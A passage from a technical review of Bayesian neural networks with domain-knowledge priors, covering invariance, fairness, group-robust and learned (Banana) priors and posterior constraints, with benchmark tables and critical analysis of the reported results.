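Du and colleagues first built a regression problem with two rules that fit the training data almost equally well. The inputs x, y and z range from −2 to 2, and the target is x³ + y². The training set contains only points where y + z³ is within 0.05 of the target, while the test set covers the full input range. A prior that required invariance to g = y + z³ led to much lower test error than a Gaussian prior alone. The cosine approximation did about as well as a 25-step search for the push and ran faster.

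The prior succeeded because the user already knew which rule was wrong, but the correct rule does not satisfy the constraint exactly. At the point (1, 1, 1), the gradient of x³ + y² is (3, 2, 0) and that of g is (0, 1, 3), so the squared cosine is 0.03. A network that had learned g would have a squared cosine of 1, so a moderate λ easily separates the two rules. A large enough λ would also push the network away from the correct rule.

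They also tested the prior with variational inference on a two-dimensional classification problem. The training data contained only points where x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² have the same sign, and that sign was the label. The gradients of these two functions are perpendicular everywhere, so a network can depend on one and be invariant to the other. The choice of function for g controlled where the sampled networks placed the boundary between the classes.

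In their main experiment with real data, Du and colleagues predicted re-arrest using COMPAS. Because other features can reveal race, they trained a logistic classifier to predict race from the inputs and used its output as g instead of the recorded race. As they raised λ, the average penalty and the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates fell to zero, and the difference in mean prediction between black and white defendants shrank. The loss of accuracy was modest at first and grew later, which matters because a model whose predictions are unrelated to the outcome also has equal error rates.

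These results come from a MAP network, so they don't show how a posterior would behave. MAP estimation can make a penalty prior look stricter than it is. In the hiring model, the most probable w₂ under the penalty prior is zero for any λ, but draws from that prior at λ = 12 have a standard deviation of 0.20.

The prior also does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. The gradient of a logistic classifier points in the same direction at every input, so invariance to it removes sensitivity in only that direction. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5 within each group, and only x₁ differs between the groups on average, by 1. The best linear classifier of race then uses x₁ − 0.5x₂, because subtracting part of x₂ removes variation in x₁ that is unrelated to race. The model f = 0.5x₁ + x₂ does not change along this classifier's gradient, but its average output still differs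 by 0.5 between the groups.

Du and colleagues regard their invariance rule as a form of individual fairness, in which two people are similar if they differ only in race as measured by g. They prefer it to demographic parity because parity can exclude a perfectly accurate model. The regression problem shows that their rule can exclude one too.

The prior also changed how the COMPAS network used other features. Being between 25 and 45 no longer lowered the predicted risk, and a record of several minor juvenile offences raised it more than before. The penalty covers only race, so someone would have to judge whether those changes are fair.

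Monotonicity priors had no measurable benefit. On the Adult dataset, which involves predicting income from census records, test accuracy was 84.96% with a Gaussian prior and 84.98% with the monotonicity prior, a difference well within the variation between runs. The ordinary BNN had already learned to be monotone almost everywhere. The same happened when predicting the strength of concrete, where g was an expert's formula based on the concrete's age and the ratio of water to cement and similar materials. Du and colleagues suggest that monotonicity may also have less effect because it only forbids one sign of the response, while invariance fixes the response at zero. The simpler explanation, that a prior adds nothing when the data already contain the same information, fits both datasets.

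An expert might know a causal effect other than the controlled direct effect. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of effect, using the example of a drug that affects body mass index and may also change how much people exercise. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when everyone has the same fixed level of exercise. The natural direct effect holds each person's exercise at the level it would have had without the drug. The total effect includes any change in exercise that the drug causes. An expert who knows the total effect from an ordinary trial would put the wrong number into the prior by encoding it as a controlled direct effect.

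### An imagined observation of robustness

Rudner and colleagues use a penalty prior to raise worst-group accuracy. They start from an imagined observation, ẑ = 1, which means "this network is robust across groups", and define its probability as

p(ẑ = 1 | w) = exp(−λ E[c(x, y, w)])

where c is a non-negative cost and the average is over examples with known labels and groups. By Bayes' rule, the distribution over weights given ẑ = 1 is proportional to p(w) exp(−λ E[c]), which is a penalty prior with φ = E[c]. Nobody ever observes ẑ, so all of the knowledge lies in the choice of the cost and the examples.

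The cost is the network's ordinary loss ℓ, computed after a harmful change to the weights:

c(x, y, w) = ℓ(y, f(x; w + ρε)), with ε = ∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖

The vector ε points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ρ sets the size of the change to the weights. Measuring the loss after this change addresses the shortage of examples from rare groups, because a network can fit a few photographs with weights so finely tuned that it fails on new ones. A small change to such weights raises the loss sharply. If the loss grows as ½k times the squared distance from its minimum, a change of size ρ = 0.15 adds about 0.01 when k = 1 but 1.1 when k = 100. The prior therefore favours weights around which the loss stays low.

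The average also gives rare groups extra weight. With N examples in total and N_g in group g, the weights are proportional to (N/N_g)^γ, where a larger γ favours rare groups more strongly.

Training has three steps. Rudner and colleagues first fine-tune a pretrained network in the ordinary way, without using group membership. They then build the prior from a smaller set of examples with known groups, for which they use 85% of each benchmark's validation set. Finally they refit either the whole network or only its last layer, by minimising

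ordinary loss + (τ/2)‖w − μ‖² + λ E[c]

where μ is the centre of the Gaussian prior and τ its precision.

This is again MAP estimation. Rudner and colleagues mention full Bayesian inference as a possible next step, but it could be difficult because they treat ε as a constant when differentiating the cost. They acknowledge that this changes the prior density to one they may not be able to write down. With many weights, the update rule need not be the gradient of any density at all. An optimiser can still use such a rule, but a sampler needs a well-defined distribution.

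The prior needs both labels and group membership. In the experiments, the ordinary loss in the final step used the same validation examples as the prior, so each of their labels counted twice, once as data and once as prior knowledge.

### Worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks

Rudner and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are misleadingly common in contradictions.

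The table compares their worst-group accuracies, in per cent, with those of several other methods. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on balanced data. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compares the later method in the last row directly with the group-aware prior.

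| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Group-aware prior, last layer | 93.2 | 90.2 | 74.3 |
| Group-aware prior, all layers | 93.8 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| Prototype ensemble (2025) | 94.1 | 90.3 | 75.3 |

The group-aware prior greatly improves on ordinary training, but it lowers average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, 3.8 on CelebA and 0.3 on MultiNLI. Its advantage over the other robust methods is small. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% in that group has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the differences among the robust methods.

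Much of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from the validation data rather than the form of the prior. The validation set contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. The background therefore does not help to distinguish the classes, and a model refitted on these images gains little by relying on it. On this benchmark, the upweighting favours a class and leaves the backgrounds balanced. With γ = 4, the two waterbird groups get at least 40 times the total weight of the two landbird groups.

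The change to the weights mattered most on CelebA. When Rudner and colleagues removed it and retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.2% to 83.2%. It fell by only 0.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on MultiNLI.

### Later methods for rare groups

To and colleagues built a non-Bayesian prototype ensemble, which keeps the trained network fixed and replaces its last layer with 15 classifiers. Each classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest "prototype", a learned point in the network's internal representation. A penalty keeps prototypes of the same class from resembling one another, so that different classifiers pick up different subgroups.

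This method can also work without group membership. Its worst-group accuracy was then still 94.1% on Waterbirds, but it fell to 84.6% on CelebA and 70.9% on MultiNLI. The balanced backgrounds in Waterbirds' validation set would explain the difference, since To and colleagues also train their classifiers on validation data. In CelebA's validation set, blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1, so knowing the groups still helps.

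*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training example affects the worst-group loss on a separate set of examples with known groups, and adjusts the training example's weight accordingly. It reports an average gain of 1.0 percentage point in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method with the same number of group labels.

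Differences this small are hard to compare across papers. Ordinary training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the work of Sagawa and colleagues and 74.9% in the table above. To and colleagues obtained 69.1% with one training recipe and 77.9% with longer training and more image augmentation. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which refits only the last layer of four pretrained networks, reports worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% for ordinary training across its settings on Waterbirds and CelebA.

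A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that approximates a full posterior under a group-aware prior, or that applies guiding functions to larger BNNs.

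## Learning a prior from a loss that encodes domain knowledge

Inference with a penalty prior has to compute φ at every step, and again for every new dataset. This can take a lot of computation. Penalising an input gradient, for instance, requires differentiating the network twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. In 2024, Sam and colleagues proposed a method called Banana, which computes φ only in a first stage that uses no labels. This stage produces a Gaussian distribution over weights that favours networks with a small φ, and the Gaussian then serves as the prior for ordinary inference.

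### From a loss to a Gaussian

The user supplies a domain-knowledge loss φ(h, x) that applies to one network h and one input x at a time. Banana treats compliance as if someone had measured it. For each unlabelled input xᵢ, it imagines an observation equal to φ(h_w, xᵢ) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, and assumes that this observation came out as zero. Here h_w is the network with weights w. The probability of seeing n such zeros is proportional to

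exp( −(1/(2τ²)) Σᵢ φ(h_w, xᵢ)² )

With τ = 1 and ten inputs, a network with φ = 1 at every input is weighted by a factor of exp(−5), or about 0.007, relative to a network that complies everywhere. Multiplying this factor by an isotropic Gaussian p₀(w) gives Banana's target distribution. It is a penalty prior with the sum of φ² as its domain-knowledge loss and 1/(2τ²) as its multiplier, so a smaller τ makes the rule stricter.

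This distribution has no simple form, so Banana uses variational inference to find a Gaussian q close to it. Up to a constant, it maximises

ELBO(q) = −(1/(2τ²)) E[ Σᵢ φ(h_w, xᵢ)² ] − KL(q ‖ p₀)

This is the usual evidence lower bound, except that a compliance term replaces the term for fit to the labels. Each training step draws weights from q, computes φ on a batch of unlabelled inputs, and adjusts the mean and covariance of q.

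In the second stage, q takes the place of the usual prior in Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) q(w)

A sampler such as SGLD needs only the gradients of log p(D | w) and log q(w). The gradient of log q(w) takes little compute because q is Gaussian, and φ does not appear in either gradient.

The amortised OC-BNN of Yang and colleagues also learns a Gaussian in advance, but it needs a target prediction for every input and treats all weights as independent. Banana needs only a measure of how much a constraint is violated, so it can handle constraints on gradients.

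Minimising KL(q ‖ target) heavily penalises a q that puts probability where the target has almost none, but barely penalises one that misses a region where the target has plenty. If the networks that comply form several separate clusters in weight space, q therefore tends to concentrate on one of them. The learned prior can then assign almost no probability to networks in the other clusters that comply just as well.

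### Correlated weights

A Gaussian over n weights has a covariance matrix with about n²/2 distinct entries. For DecoyMNIST, the digit dataset with a misleading grey patch, Sam and colleagues use a network with 8 hidden units. It has about 6,400 weights, so its full covariance matrix would have about 20 million distinct entries. Banana instead uses a low-rank approximation. In the usual construction, this means

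w = μ + Vz + independent noise

where V is a matrix with n rows and r columns, and z contains r independent standard Gaussian variables. Each column of V is a direction in which many weights change together. The cost grows as O(rn), and for r = 20 the matrix V has about 127,000 entries.

The two-weight hiring model from earlier shows why such shared directions matter. Its parity penalty exp(−12g²), where g = 0.5w₁ + w₂ is the gap in average scores, makes the two weights negatively correlated in the exact prior. If q is restricted to independent weights, variational inference gives w₁ and w₂ variances of 1/7 and 1/25.

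| Prior in the hiring model | Std. dev. of w₁ (skill) | Std. dev. of w₂ (group) | Std. dev. of g (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity penalty | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Closest independent Gaussians | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The independent version restricts the weight on skill far more than the penalty requires, yet still allows larger gaps. Letting the two weights vary together along a single shared direction fixes both problems. The gap does not change when w₁ rises by 1 and w₂ falls by 0.5, so q can spread out freely in that direction.

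*Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) supports this for real networks. It fits weight distributions to several priors over functions and finds that the fitted distributions are not Gaussian in shape, but that capturing the correlations between weights matters more than capturing the shape.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Sam and colleagues test the method with four losses:

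| Data | Task | Knowledge | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | Recognise a digit | The background is irrelevant | Squared length of the input gradient over background pixels |
| Folktables | Predict who is employed | Black and white people should receive positive predictions at equal rates | Squared difference between the two rates |
| MIMIC-IV | Predict treatment for low blood pressure | Two clinical rules say when to treat | max(1 − h(x), 0) if a rule covers x, otherwise 0 |
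| Double pendulum | Predict the next state | Friction can only remove energy | max(E(h(x)) − E(x), 0) |

Folktables consists of US survey data, and the test uses the 2018 records for Alabama. The clinical rules are the lactate and creatinine rules that Yang and colleagues used in 2020. MIMIC-IV is a newer version of the intensive-care database they used. Each example is one hour of a patient's stay, labeled by whether the patient was then receiving a drug to raise blood pressure. In the pendulum task, a state consists of the angles and angular velocities of two connected pendulums, and E is the state's total energy.

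The fairness loss does not fit the method's definition, because φ(h, x) should depend on one input and a parity gap needs a batch of people. Squaring the measured gap also makes the estimate too large on average, because the noise no longer cancels. In the earlier example with 50 people from each group and no real gap, the average squared difference is 0.0084. The derivation counts one imagined observation per input and does not determine how many a batch should count as.

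Two of the losses already square the parity gap or background gradient, and the Gaussian noise model squares φ again, so the penalty grows with the fourth power of the gap or gradient. Halving a gap divides its penalty by 16. As a result, the prior penalizes large violations heavily, but its penalties for small ones are nearly equal.

### Results after training

Sam and colleagues compare Banana with three other priors: an isotropic Gaussian, a Gaussian whose scale they tune by maximising an approximation to the evidence, and a weight prior fitted to match a Gaussian process. The table also includes a version of Banana with independent weights. Errors are standard errors over five runs. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random treated case a higher score than a random untreated one.

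| Prior | DecoyMNIST accuracy (%) | DecoyMNIST φ | MIMIC-IV AUROC | MIMIC-IV φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 76.41 ± 0.71 | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 0.6981 ± 0.0003 | 0.1624 ± 0.0005 |
| Tuned Gaussian | 76.47 ± 0.70 | 1.14 ± 0.04 | 0.6980 ± 0.0002 | 0.1625 ± 0.0009 |
| Gaussian process match | 75.49 ± 0.70 | 1.54 ± 0.04 | 0.6979 ± 0.0002 | 0.1628 ± 0.0008 |
| Banana, independent weights | 76.52 ± 0.72 | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.6977 ± 0.0003 | 0.1628 ± 0.0012 |
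| Banana | 78.21 ± 0.40 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.6983 ± 0.0001 | 0.1619 ± 0.0005 |

On DecoyMNIST, Banana more than halves φ compared with the isotropic Gaussian and raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The gain has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it is probably real but imprecisely measured. It is also small compared with what is possible on this benchmark. In 2017, Ross and colleagues restored accuracy to about 96% with an ordinary gradient penalty, although their network was probably larger than one with 8 hidden units.

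The version with independent weights has an even lower φ than the full version, but almost the same accuracy as the isotropic prior. Reducing the background gradient was therefore not enough to improve accuracy. Sam and colleagues conclude that the low-rank version captures the knowledge better, but on DecoyMNIST it does better only on accuracy.

The clinical differences are all within error. Sam and colleagues point out that the clinical loss overlaps with the ordinary training objective, since both reward predicting treatment for patients who need it.

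The physics result is the clearest of the four:

| Prior | Pendulum prediction error | Pendulum φ |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.0036 ± 0.0001 | 0.0319 ± 0.0026 |
| Tuned Gaussian | 0.0043 ± 0.0006 | 0.0367 ± 0.0100 |
| Banana, independent weights | 0.0046 ± 0.0005 | 0.0170 ± 0.0050 |
| Banana | 0.0041 ± 0.0007 | 0.0025 ± 0.0010 |

Banana reduces the average energy violation by 92%. Its predictions are slightly worse than those with the isotropic prior, but the difference is within error. Sam and colleagues say the predictions did not improve because the 18,000 labelled examples are enough to learn the motion without help. The correlations between weights clearly helped here, since the violation was about seven times as large with independent weights.

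For fairness, they plot the accuracy of individual posterior samples on Folktables against φ and draw the frontier of the best trade-offs. Banana's samples reached lower values of φ with no loss of accuracy. However, the frontier shows only the best samples, while a BNN's prediction averages over all of them. The plot also includes no measured difference or error.

The averaging method also affects the results. The posterior predictive averages probabilities, but Sam and colleagues average logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Averaging logits gives more weight to a very confident network. If two networks give a yes-or-no answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, the average probability is about 0.70, while averaging the logits gives 0.89. On DecoyMNIST, averaging the networks' final answers instead of their logits lowered Banana's accuracy from 78.21% to 77.51%.

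### What the prior contains before training

One can also draw networks directly from the learned prior, before any labels come in, and measure φ. Sam and colleagues did this with ten draws in each run:

| Prior | DecoyMNIST | Folktables | MIMIC-IV | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.2617 ± 0.0168 | 0.0173 ± 0.0056 | 0.2867 ± 0.0109 | 134 ± 10 |
| Banana | 0.0186 ± 0.0023 | 0.0119 ± 0.0099 | 0.0006 ± 0.001 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

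The test is inconclusive about whether the prior affects fairness. The two values correspond to typical gaps of about 13 and 11 percentage points. The values differ by 0.0054, which is less than half the standard error of that difference.

On the other three tasks φ falls sharply, but a low φ does not show that a network has learned anything useful. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge-augmented Bayesian Deep Learning For Computer Vision*, point out that a network with the same output for every input has a background gradient of zero. The other three losses have the same problem. A constant network has no parity gap, obeys both clinical rules if its answer is always "treat", and never adds energy if it always predicts that the pendulums hang motionless. Nothing in φ favours a useful network over a constant one, although the KL term keeps q from concentrating entirely on a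 single constant network.

The amount of domain knowledge that remained after training varied by dataset. On MIMIC-IV, φ was 0.0006 for networks drawn from the learned prior but 0.1619 after training on 2,000 labelled examples, almost the same as with the isotropic prior. On DecoyMNIST it rose from 0.0186 to 0.44, less than half the value with the isotropic prior, and on the pendulum it stayed very low.

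Some increase is necessary, because a network that always recommends treatment is useless. But the clinical labels removed nearly all of the prior's measurable effect. Either the labels conflict with the rules or the prior had too little weight in training.

### Richer priors

Sam and colleagues also varied the complexity of q on DecoyMNIST. Accuracy improved slightly as the rank r increased to about 20, then levelled off. A few shared directions therefore seem to be enough for a network of this size.

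Sam and colleagues then replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of K Gaussians, which can cover several clusters of compliant networks. They trained each component from a different random start, fitted a low-rank Gaussian to three points along its training path, and used that Gaussian as the prior for drawing five networks with SGLD. On average, accuracy rose steadily as K increased from 1 to 5, and they conclude that getting the full benefit requires a sufficiently complex prior.

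The number of averaged networks may explain some of this. With five networks per component, K = 1 uses 5 networks and K = 5 uses 25. In a separate test with an unchanged prior, Sam and colleagues found that accuracy on the same task rises with the number of networks up to about 15. A fair comparison would keep the total number of networks fixed while changing K.

Some evidence also suggests that a single Gaussian is less restrictive than it looks. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) learns Gaussian weight priors from collections of related datasets, and the resulting distributions over functions can be complex and have several peaks, as with step functions and images of digits. A network is a nonlinear function of its weights, so one cluster of weights can produce several distinct kinds of function. Unlike Banana, the method learns from example datasets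 rather than a stated rule, but its results suggest that fitting a Gaussian better might help as much as adding more Gaussians.

### Moving a prior to a larger network

A prior on one network's weights cannot be used for a network with a different number of weights. The usual remedy would be to rerun the first stage, but this requires access to φ, which may depend on private data or a computationally demanding program. Sam and colleagues instead fit a new prior so that the larger network's predictions resemble the original's. They hope people will publish such priors, just as people now publish pretrained networks.

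One option is to match the average prediction for each input. Another is to match the whole distribution of predictions by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(f, f′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(f, g)]

Here f and f′ are the predictions of two networks drawn from the old prior, g and g′ are the predictions of two networks drawn from the new prior, and k is a Gaussian kernel, which is large when its arguments are close. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

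The table shows φ for networks drawn from each prior. SWAG builds a Gaussian from several weight settings visited during training.

| Prior for the larger network | DecoyMNIST | Folktables | MIMIC-IV | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.4963 | 0.0231 | 0.2932 | 180 |
| Average matched directly | 0.0288 | 0.0111 | 0.0034 | 970 |
| Average and variance matched directly | 0.0291 | 0.0218 | 0.0857 | 339 |
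| MMD | 0.0288 | 0.0200 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| Average matched with SWAG | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Matching the average directly produced violations on the pendulum five times as large as those under the isotropic prior. An average can satisfy the constraint even when no single network does. For example, if half the networks predict a state too far to the left and the other half predict one too far to the right, their average may be a low-energy state in the middle.

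Matching the average with SWAG gave the lowest φ on every task, but two of the values are suspiciously low. The transferred prior's φ is about a twelfth of the original Banana prior's 0.0186 on DecoyMNIST, and about an eighth of the original's 0.0119 on Folktables. A faithful copy should violate the domain knowledge about as much as the original does. The transferred prior may therefore be narrower than the original or closer to constant networks, and we cannot tell from φ alone whether either is true or whether the prior encodes the domain knowledge better. Sam and colleagues measured only φ for these priors, so it is unknown whether they make a larger network more accurate after training.

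### Comparison with ordinary penalised training

A simpler way to use φ is to train a single network while minimising the data loss plus λφ. Sam and colleagues report this comparison in an appendix, together with an ensemble that averages several such networks:

| Method | DecoyMNIST accuracy (%) | DecoyMNIST φ | MIMIC-IV AUROC | MIMIC-IV φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 70.54 ± 1.64 | 0.31 ± 0.08 | 0.6987 ± 0.0011 | 0.1697 ± 0.0131 |
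| Penalised network | 78.98 ± 1.39 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.6993 ± 0.0026 | 0.1684 ± 0.0026 |
| Ensemble of penalised networks | 81.80 ± 0.36 | 0.14 ± 0.01 | 0.6982 ± 0.0017 | 0.1623 ± 0.0027 |
| Banana | 78.21 ± 0.40 | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.6983 ± 0.0001 | 0.1619 ± 0.0005 |

On DecoyMNIST, a single penalised network is about as accurate as Banana, and its φ is less than a third of Banana's. The ensemble is 3.6 points more accurate than Banana, a difference well outside the error. The clinical results are again too close to tell the methods apart.

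The network trained without any knowledge is the least accurate of the four, yet its φ of 0.31 is lower than Banana's, so φ can't be used to compare how much different methods rely on the patch. The background gradient depends on the scale of a network's outputs as well as on which pixels it uses, and Sam and colleagues found that gradients on this task were sensitive to the scale of the initial weights. A measure that ignores scale, such as the cosine used by Du and colleagues, would be easier to interpret.

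On the pendulum, the penalised network and Banana have similar violations (0.0035 and 0.0025, within error). The prediction errors were 0.186 for a penalised network, 0.0041 for Banana and 0.00032 for the ensemble. Averaging M networks with independent errors typically reduces the error by a factor of √M, so averaging alone would take more than 300,000 networks to reduce it from 0.186 to 0.00032. Either the ensemble differed in some other way or one of the figures is wrong, so this comparison should carry little weight.

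Sam and colleagues reply that computing φ adds less work for Banana than for an ensemble. An ensemble computes φ while training each of its members, whereas Banana computes it only while learning the prior and can then draw any number of networks. If φ adds c units of computation to one training run, it adds Mc to an ensemble of M networks and roughly c to Banana. This advantage matters when φ takes a lot of computation or when many people reuse the same prior.

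In these experiments the saving was small because Banana averaged only three networks on DecoyMNIST and five elsewhere. Learning the prior took 10 to 30 passes through the data, comparable to the 10 to 20 passes for one penalised network on DecoyMNIST. Every new τ or r requires learning the prior again, just as every new λ requires retraining a penalised network.

*Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge*, an early workshop version from 2023, claimed only that the method was better than standard BNNs and "comparable to frequentist approaches". The later results support roughly that claim on MIMIC-IV, but on DecoyMNIST the penalised ensemble is better than the method.

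### How much the learned prior counts

The strength of a prior should reflect how firmly someone holds a belief. In Banana, it also depends on the number of unlabelled inputs, because each one adds an imagined observation of zero. In the hiring model, let φ be |w₂|, the size of the weight on the group, and let τ be 1. With n unlabelled applicants, the prior variance of w₂ is 1/(1 + n), so its standard deviation is 0.20 with 24 applicants and 0.02 with 2,400.

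Adding applicants only repeats the user's assumption that the group should not matter, without adding evidence for it. Because φ² is summed over the inputs, two people with the same belief and the same τ will have different priors if they have different amounts of unlabelled data. One could correct for this by averaging φ² instead, or by increasing τ² in proportion to n.

Sam and colleagues choose τ from a short list by performance on validation data, whereas Marsh and colleagues learn the tolerance of their linear equations together with the weights. Learning τ in the same way would be risky here. For n inputs with an average squared violation m, the log-probability of the imagined zeros is

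−n log τ − nm/(2τ²) + constant

which is largest at τ² = m. The tolerance would therefore adapt to whatever violations the networks already have. For a constant network with m = 0, the expression grows without limit as τ shrinks, so the constant network would appear infinitely good. A prior on τ that rules out very small values would prevent this.

The weight on the prior term sets how much the learned prior influences training relative to the labelled data. Bayes' rule adds log q(w) to a log-likelihood summed over all N examples. Many programs average the data loss over the examples instead, and then the prior term needs a weight of 1/N to keep the same balance. This weight is 0.0005 for the 2,000 clinical examples and about 0.00006 for the 18,000 pendulum examples.

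Sam and colleagues multiply the KL term by a factor β to balance the prior against the labels. They try values from 0.1 to 0.001 on the clinical data. Relative to Bayes' rule, these values make the prior 2 to 200 times too strong if the data loss is an average, or 10 to 1,000 times too weak if it is a sum. The paper does not specify which it is and links to no code, so readers cannot tell from β alone whether the prior is too strong or too weak.

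Their list of settings also includes a "prior weight" between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹¹. If this weight multiplies the learned prior during training on labels, the prior is far too weak under either convention. Even with an averaged loss, the largest value they try on the clinical data, 10⁻⁶, is 500 times too small. In the hiring model, weakening a prior by a factor of 500 would raise the standard deviation of w₂ from 0.20 to 4.5, much wider than the default of 1. That would explain why the clinical rules had so little effect after training.

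The "prior weight" may instead apply to the isotropic Gaussian in the first stage. Then the learned prior could keep its full strength, but almost nothing would stop q from collapsing onto a narrow set of networks with φ near zero, including constant ones. Only the code could show which interpretation is correct.

### Reruns and a successor

The 2024 paper has no revised version, and a limited search found no replication of its fairness, clinical or pendulum experiments. Ma and colleagues, who did not take part in the original work, reran Banana on other tasks and proposed a successor.

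Their method also begins by learning a prior from φ without labels. It trains one network for three to five passes to make φ small, and then places a Gaussian around it whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's curvature. The prior is therefore narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly break the rule. To discourage constant networks, Ma and colleagues add the penalty

E[ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − ‖ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ‖)² ]

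where zᵢ is the last hidden layer's response to input i and ŷᵢ is the network's output. Inputs with different hidden responses must then have different outputs. But the penalty is also zero if the hidden responses are themselves the same for every input, so it does not exclude constant networks entirely.

The second stage trains on labels with φ still in the objective and increases φ's multiplier whenever the violations fall too slowly, so that the labels don't outweigh the rule.

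One of their tests uses CIFAR-10 and requires predictions to stay the same when a photograph loses its colour. The last column of the table shows how much the predictions change.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | 92.31 ± 0.31 | 0.362 ± 0.045 |
| Banana | 92.88 ± 0.27 | 0.305 ± 0.192 |
| Adaptive penalty without a learned prior | 92.67 ± 0.08 | 0.123 ± 0.009 |
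| Adaptive penalty with a learned prior | 93.13 ± 0.06 | 0.115 ± 0.016 |

Banana's advantage over the Gaussian prior is small, and the error on its violation is too large to distinguish it from the Gaussian prior's. An automatically generated summary on the website Papernotes gives a much larger gain for a rerun on DecoyMNIST, from 80.21% with a Gaussian prior to 91.32% with Banana. Ma and colleagues used layers of 50 units, so if those figures are right, their 1.8-point gain may understate what the method can do with a larger network.

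Ablations by Ma and colleagues on DecoyMNIST suggest that most of the benefit comes from enforcing the rule during training. Accuracy was 98.33% with the adaptive penalty alone and 98.37% with the learned prior added. A fixed penalty reached only 85.70%, or 86.40% when training started from the learned prior. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty has to adapt. However, the fixed penalty of Ross and colleagues did much better than theirs, so a poorly chosen multiplier may explain part of the difference.

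## Constraints placed on the posterior

Enough labelled data can outweigh any rule that a prior encourages but does not enforce. For example, the output-constrained prior of Yang and colleagues changed almost nothing when the training data already covered the cases in its rule. Another approach is to set a limit on how much the rule may be violated and require the posterior to stay within it, regardless of the labels.

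### The closest distribution that complies

One can restate Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem. Of all distributions q over the weights, the posterior is the one that minimises

KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log p(D | w)]

This is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed and no restriction to a simple family. In 2014, Jun Zhu, Ning Chen and Eric Xing added conditions to this problem, an approach known as regularised Bayesian inference. In the version that Huang and colleagues give, it minimises

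KL(q ‖ posterior) + U(u), where q may violate the condition by at most u

and U is a cost for the violation. If no violation is allowed, the result is the distribution closest to the posterior that meets the condition.

Many useful conditions concern an average and have the form E[g(w)] ≤ 0. To keep the average domain-knowledge loss φ below a tolerance ε, for instance, one sets g(w) = φ(w) − ε. Chamon, Karimi and Korba (2024), in *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo*, set out the solution for conditions of this kind. The derivation starts by attaching a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the condition:

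L(q, λ) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + λE[g(w)]

Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into

L(q, λ) = E[ log q(w) − log( p(w | D) exp(−λg(w)) ) ]

The product inside the second logarithm becomes a probability density once it is divided by its total, c(λ). Calling that density q_λ gives

L(q, λ) = KL(q ‖ q_λ) − log c(λ)

For a given λ, only the KL term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q_λ. The search over all distributions therefore reduces to a search for one number. The right multiplier, λ*, maximises −log c(λ). This function is concave, and its slope is the average of g under q_λ, so the maximum lies where that average is zero. If the posterior already meets the condition, λ* is zero and the posterior stays the same.

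With g = φ − ε, the constant ε cancels and the solution is

q*(w) ∝ p(D | w) p(w) exp(−λ*φ(w))

The last two factors are a penalty prior, so a posterior constraint on an average gives the same answer as a penalty prior with multiplier λ*. But λ* depends on the labels, so nobody could have written this "prior" down before seeing them.

The result holds even when φ is a complicated function of a network's weights, because the problem is convex in q. It requires that some distribution at a finite KL divergence from the posterior strictly satisfies the constraint. If φ is never negative, no distribution can strictly satisfy a constraint of zero violation, because the average of φ cannot be below zero. No finite multiplier λ can then remove the violating networks, because exp(−λφ) only makes them less probable.

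### Fixing the multiplier or fixing the tolerance

The weight w₂ on the group in the earlier hiring model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose w₂ is the only unknown, its prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the labels has variance 1. Half of the applicants have x₂ = 1, and the labels alone suggest w₂ = 1. Each applicant with x₂ = 1 adds 1 to the precision, which is one divided by the variance. With the penalty exp(−λw₂²), the posterior after n applicants has

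precision = 1 + n/2 + 2λ and mean = (n/2) / (1 + n/2 + 2λ)

The table compares a fixed λ of 12 with the requirement that E[w₂²] be at most 0.04.

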